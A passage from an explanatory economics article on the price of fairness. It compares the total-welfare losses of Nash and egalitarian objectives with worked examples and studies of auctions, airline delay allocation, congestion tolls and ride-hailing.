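With ten participants, these limits are about 47% and 67%. Both are special cases of a formula that gives the following limits for the whole CES family.

| Objective | 4 participants | 10 participants | 100 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| CES welfare with ρ = 1/2 | 18% | 34% | 64% |
| Nash welfare (ρ → 0) | 25% | 47% | 81% |
| CES welfare with ρ = −1 | 30% | 56% | 90% |
| Egalitarian welfare (ρ → −∞) | 36% | 67% | 96% |

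With four participants, the limit on the loss of total welfare rises only from 30% to 36% as ρ falls from −1 to minus infinity. Bertsimas and colleagues conclude that a planner who wants ρ below −1 might as well maximize the minimum.

Losses this large occur when helping some participants takes much more from others. Suppose nine users share three network links, each with a capacity of 1. Three users each need a different link, and the other six need all three links. The total is highest, at 3, when the first three users have all the capacity, because each unit given to one of the other six takes a unit from each of those three. The product is highest when the first three get 1/3 each and the other six get 1/9 each, for a total of 1.67. That is a loss of 44%, the limit for nine participants. For nine users, the loss from maximising the minimum is largest with five links, five users who each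 need a different link and four who need them all. Maximising the minimum then gives everyone 1/5, and the total falls from 5 to 1.8, a loss of 64%.

A data market could have the same structure if six firms wanted data that would harm each of three rivals as much as it helped the buyer.

In the two-buyer example, maximising the product loses 14% of total welfare and maximising the minimum loses 27%, which exceed the limits of 9% and 11% that these formulas give for two participants. The losses are larger because A's best possible utility is 1.00 and B's is only 0.40. A more general formula in the same paper takes this ratio into account and gives limits of 30% and 44%. If we divide each firm's utility by its best possible value, the medium bundle has the highest product and minimum and ties for the highest sum, so the price of fairness is zero. The price of fairness is therefore meaningful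 only if the utilities already share a common unit, such as dollars.

However much the best possible utilities differ, maximizing the product never loses more than 1 − 1/n of the highest total:

1. At the highest product, no feasible change can make the sum of everyone's percentage gains positive (proportional fairness).
2. Suppose the planner switched to one person's favorite outcome. The other n − 1 people could lose at most 100% each, so that person's gain can't exceed (n − 1) × 100%. Otherwise, the sum would be positive.
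3. Everyone therefore already has at least 1/n of their best possible utility, and the total is at least 1/n of its maximum.

With the three water buyers, for example, maximising the product loses half of the total value, and the most it could lose with three people is two thirds. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023) proves that the exact worst case for n people is a loss of 1 − 1/n. It finds the same worst case for a form of max-min fairness that matches Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution when there are two people.

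Maximising the plain minimum offers no such protection. If there is one unit of water, worth 1,000 to A and 1 to B, the minimum is highest when their utilities are equal. A then gets about a thousandth of the water, and total welfare falls from a possible 1,000 to about 2.

### A seller and several buyers

In *Pareto-Efficient Multi-Buyer Mechanisms*, Babaioff, Chen and colleagues (2026) study a seller with one item and n buyers, whose private values are drawn independently from the same distribution. Total welfare is the seller's revenue plus the buyers' gains. It is highest in an ordinary second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The price of fairness isn't zero, even though payments are possible, because the planner can't see the buyers' values.

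How much total welfare is lost by maximising the product depends on who counts as a participant. If the buyers count as a single participant, the product is the seller's expected revenue times the buyers' combined expected gain. Maximising it always achieves at least half of the highest possible total. This follows from the three steps above with n = 2, since each side gets at least half of the most it could get, and the two maximums add up to at least the highest total.

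The other option is to multiply the utilities of all n + 1 traders. The buyers then contribute n factors and the seller only one, so raising every buyer's gain by 1% counts about as much as raising revenue by n%. With many buyers, the planner cares almost entirely about the buyers' gains. For some distributions, the best policy for buyers as a group is to give the item to one of them at random for free, since competition would only raise the price. But then an average buyer gets the item instead of the one who values it most. Babaioff and colleagues prove that the share of total welfare achieved can get arbitrarily close to zero as the market grows.

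The loss is likely to be smaller in practice than that result suggests. In the example that proves it, the highest value grows only with the square root of the logarithm of n. With a million buyers, maximising the product of all utilities still achieves at least 47% of the highest total, and a loss of 90% would require more than 10¹³⁶ buyers.

Both versions do much better with certain distributions that have many high values, including the exponential and many Pareto distributions. They then achieve at least (n − 1)/n of the highest total, which is 90% with ten buyers and 99% with 100. With exponential values, the average gap between the highest and second-highest values equals the average buyer's value. The buyers as a group therefore gain as much from the ordinary auction as from a free lottery, so helping them doesn't require giving the item to someone who values it less.

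These results could apply to an exclusive data licence, but not to ordinary datasets.

### Sharing delays among airlines

The most detailed measurements come from air traffic. When bad weather reduces capacity, the US Federal Aviation Administration must decide which flights to delay. At the time of Bertsimas and colleagues' study, it prioritised flights by the original schedule. Researchers had proposed schedules with about 10% less total delay, but nobody had adopted them, partly because it was unclear whether every airline would benefit.

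Bertsimas and colleagues calculated alternative schedules for four airlines with about 4,000 flights at 54 airports, using historical data from two days of severe weather. An airline's utility is the minutes of delay it saves compared with the existing rule. They counted delay both per flight and per passenger. The results for May 13, 2005 were as follows.

| Objective | Loss in total, by flight | Worst-off airline saves (minutes) | Loss in total, by passenger | Worst-off airline saves (thousand passenger-minutes) |
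|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare (ρ = 1) | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| ρ = 1/2 | 5.0% | 803 | 14.2% | 52 |
| Nash welfare (ρ → 0) | 6.6% | 893 | 22.7% | 76 |
| ρ = −1 | 7.6% | 930 | 26.8% | 88 |
| Egalitarian welfare (ρ → −∞) | 8.5% | 968 | 30.9% | 99 |

On the second day, July 27, 2006, the product lost 5% by flight and 21% by passenger, and the minimum lost 6% and 27%.

Maximizing the sum left at least one airline with no improvement on both days. When savings were counted by flight, maximizing the product gave the worst-off airline 92% of the highest possible minimum in May and gave up less than 7% of the total savings. The fairer objectives gave up more of the total when savings were counted by passenger. Two of the airlines carried about 1.6 times as many passengers per flight as the other two, so each minute saved for a flight with fewer passengers added less to the total.

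The losses by flight are far below the limits for four participants, which are 25% for the product and 36% for the minimum. The losses by passenger are closer to the limits. The general formula gives limits of 37% for the product and 53% for the minimum if one airline's best possible utility is 1.6 times another's. Bertsimas and colleagues still recommend choosing ρ from the worst-case limits. They argue that airlines would disagree about which past days to use as evidence, and that the limits don't depend on this choice. That is a good reason to agree on a rule in advance, but it also makes the limits a poor forecast of how much welfare the rule will lose. A regulator unwilling to risk losing more than 20% of the total would choose ρ = 1/2 from the limits, even though maximising the minimum would have lost less than 9% by flight.

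The percentages also depend on what counts as zero. The 8.5% in the table is a share of the minutes saved. Maximizing the minimum adds only 0.8% to the remaining delay counted by flight, and 3.8% counted by passenger. Airline passengers would probably care more about these last two figures.

If airlines could compensate each other, they could use the schedule with the least total delay and divide the savings equally. If a passenger-minute were worth the same amount of money to every airline, each would gain the equivalent of 144,000 passenger-minutes in May, 45% more than the 99,000 it gets when the planner maximizes the minimum without payments. Such payments may be easier to set between airlines than between firms that buy data, because regulators can observe delays.

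### Tolls and refunds

A planner can use road tolls to help the worse-off without reducing total welfare. In an invented example, 60 drivers choose between a highway, which takes as many minutes as it has drivers, and a side road, which always takes 60 minutes. Half of the drivers value a minute at $0.60 and the other half at $0.20. Without a toll, everyone takes the highway and spends 60 minutes on it. Total welfare is highest when only the 30 drivers with the higher value of time take the highway. They each save 30 minutes, and the others are no slower than before.

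Saving 30 minutes is worth $18 to one group and $6 to the other, so any toll between those amounts leads to this outcome. The planner can therefore consider fairness when choosing a toll in this range and deciding how to use the revenue.

| Toll | Who gets the revenue | Gain per driver, high value of time | Gain per driver, low value of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | The city | $10 | $0 |
| $16 | The city | $2 | $0 |
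| $8 | All drivers, equally | $14 | $4 |
| $16 | All drivers, equally | $10 | $8 |

The total gain, including the revenue, is $540 in every row, so the price of fairness is zero. With refunds, the product and the minimum are both higher at a toll of $16 than at $8, and both groups' gains approach $9 as the toll approaches $18.

*When Efficiency meets Equity in Congestion Pricing and Revenue Refunding Schemes* (2021) shows that suitable tolls and lump-sum refunds can maximize efficiency and reduce wealth inequality while leaving every user better off than without tolls, even when users differ in wealth and in how they value time. The refund must not depend on which road a driver takes, according to the textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025).

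Choosing among equally efficient tolls can help even without refunds. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Congestion Pricing for Efficiency and Equity*, modeled morning traffic on the San Francisco Bay Area's freeways, using data on traffic, travel patterns and incomes. They found all the tolls that minimize total travel time, then chose those that best combined low average costs with similar percentage changes in cost across income groups.

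In the model, the region's existing toll of $7 on every bridge made total travel time slightly higher than it would be with no tolls. Tolls that differed by income group achieved the minimum total travel time, lowered costs for every group compared with the $7 tolls, and raised slightly more revenue. Tolls that were the same for everyone also achieved the minimum, but they had to be high, and they didn't lower costs for every group. So fairness didn't increase total travel time, but only because the planner could charge people different amounts for the same road, which would require a toll agency to know drivers' incomes.

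Without tolls, total travel time in this region was only 4% above its minimum, so the choice of tolls may matter more for who pays than for how much time people save.

If the toll revenue is not returned, whether a toll helps can depend on the objective. Shilov and colleagues show this with an example of two travelers and a congested road. They compare tolls by the price of anarchy, a ratio that is lower when the equilibrium is closer to the best outcome. A toll of 4 worsens the ratio from 1.055 to 1.086 for the sum, improves it from 1.134 to 1.057 for the product, and leaves it at 1.143 for the minimum.

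They also simulated 14,178 trips in Zurich by business travelers, commuters and leisure travelers. Raising the toll from 0.02 to 0.06 centimes per kilometer substantially improved the ratio for the sum, but no toll in the range they tested improved the ratio for the minimum compared with having no toll. These tolls are tiny, less than a centime for a ten-kilometer trip. Shilov and colleagues recalculated the highest possible welfare for each toll and counted the toll itself as a cost to travelers. Their ratios therefore measure how well drivers choose routes under a given toll, not how much total welfare a city would lose by setting its toll to help the worst-off.

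### Ride-hailing and pricing mistakes

Ride-hailing platforms can share out income by changing which driver gets which trip. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) simulates 1,000 vehicles serving real Manhattan requests between 8 a.m. and noon. The platform maximizes the estimated value of its assignments but also gives some weight to equalizing the number of trips per driver. As this weight rose, differences between drivers kept falling. The method achieved a better combination of fairness and total value than an earlier method.

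*RideSkill* (2026) tests a similar idea with 800 to 1,200 vehicles in the early evening. Increasing the weight on fairness reduced differences between vehicles with little effect on overall performance, as long as the platform didn't move idle vehicles. When it did, the extra weight made less difference, because the vehicles it sent to busy areas were typically those that had earned the least, which meant the efficient policy was already helping the worse-off.

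Both simulations suggest that fairness between drivers sacrifices little, but neither measures how much total welfare is lost by maximizing the product or the minimum. They measure fairness by how much drivers differ, and a platform can reduce that difference by taking trips away from busy drivers without giving them to anyone else. There is even less evidence for data markets, since Hossain and Chen's simulation tracked only the sum of utilities.

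A fairness rule can also raise total welfare if the planner or seller would otherwise make a mistake. *Learning Fair Demand Models* (2026) studies a seller that sets prices for two groups of customers after estimating their demand. If the seller overestimates what one group will pay, a cap on the highest price can increase both profit and customers' gains.

Suppose a group buys 10 − p units at a price of p, and the units cost nothing to make. The most profitable price is 5, but the seller mistakenly charges 7. It earns 21, and customers gain 4.5. A price cap of 6 raises profit to 24 and customers' gains to 8. The price of fairness can never be negative, because it compares an outcome's total welfare with the highest possible total. But a seller or regulator with poor estimates wouldn't have reached that total even without a fairness rule, so the rule can reduce total welfare by less than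 the price of fairness suggests, or even increase it.
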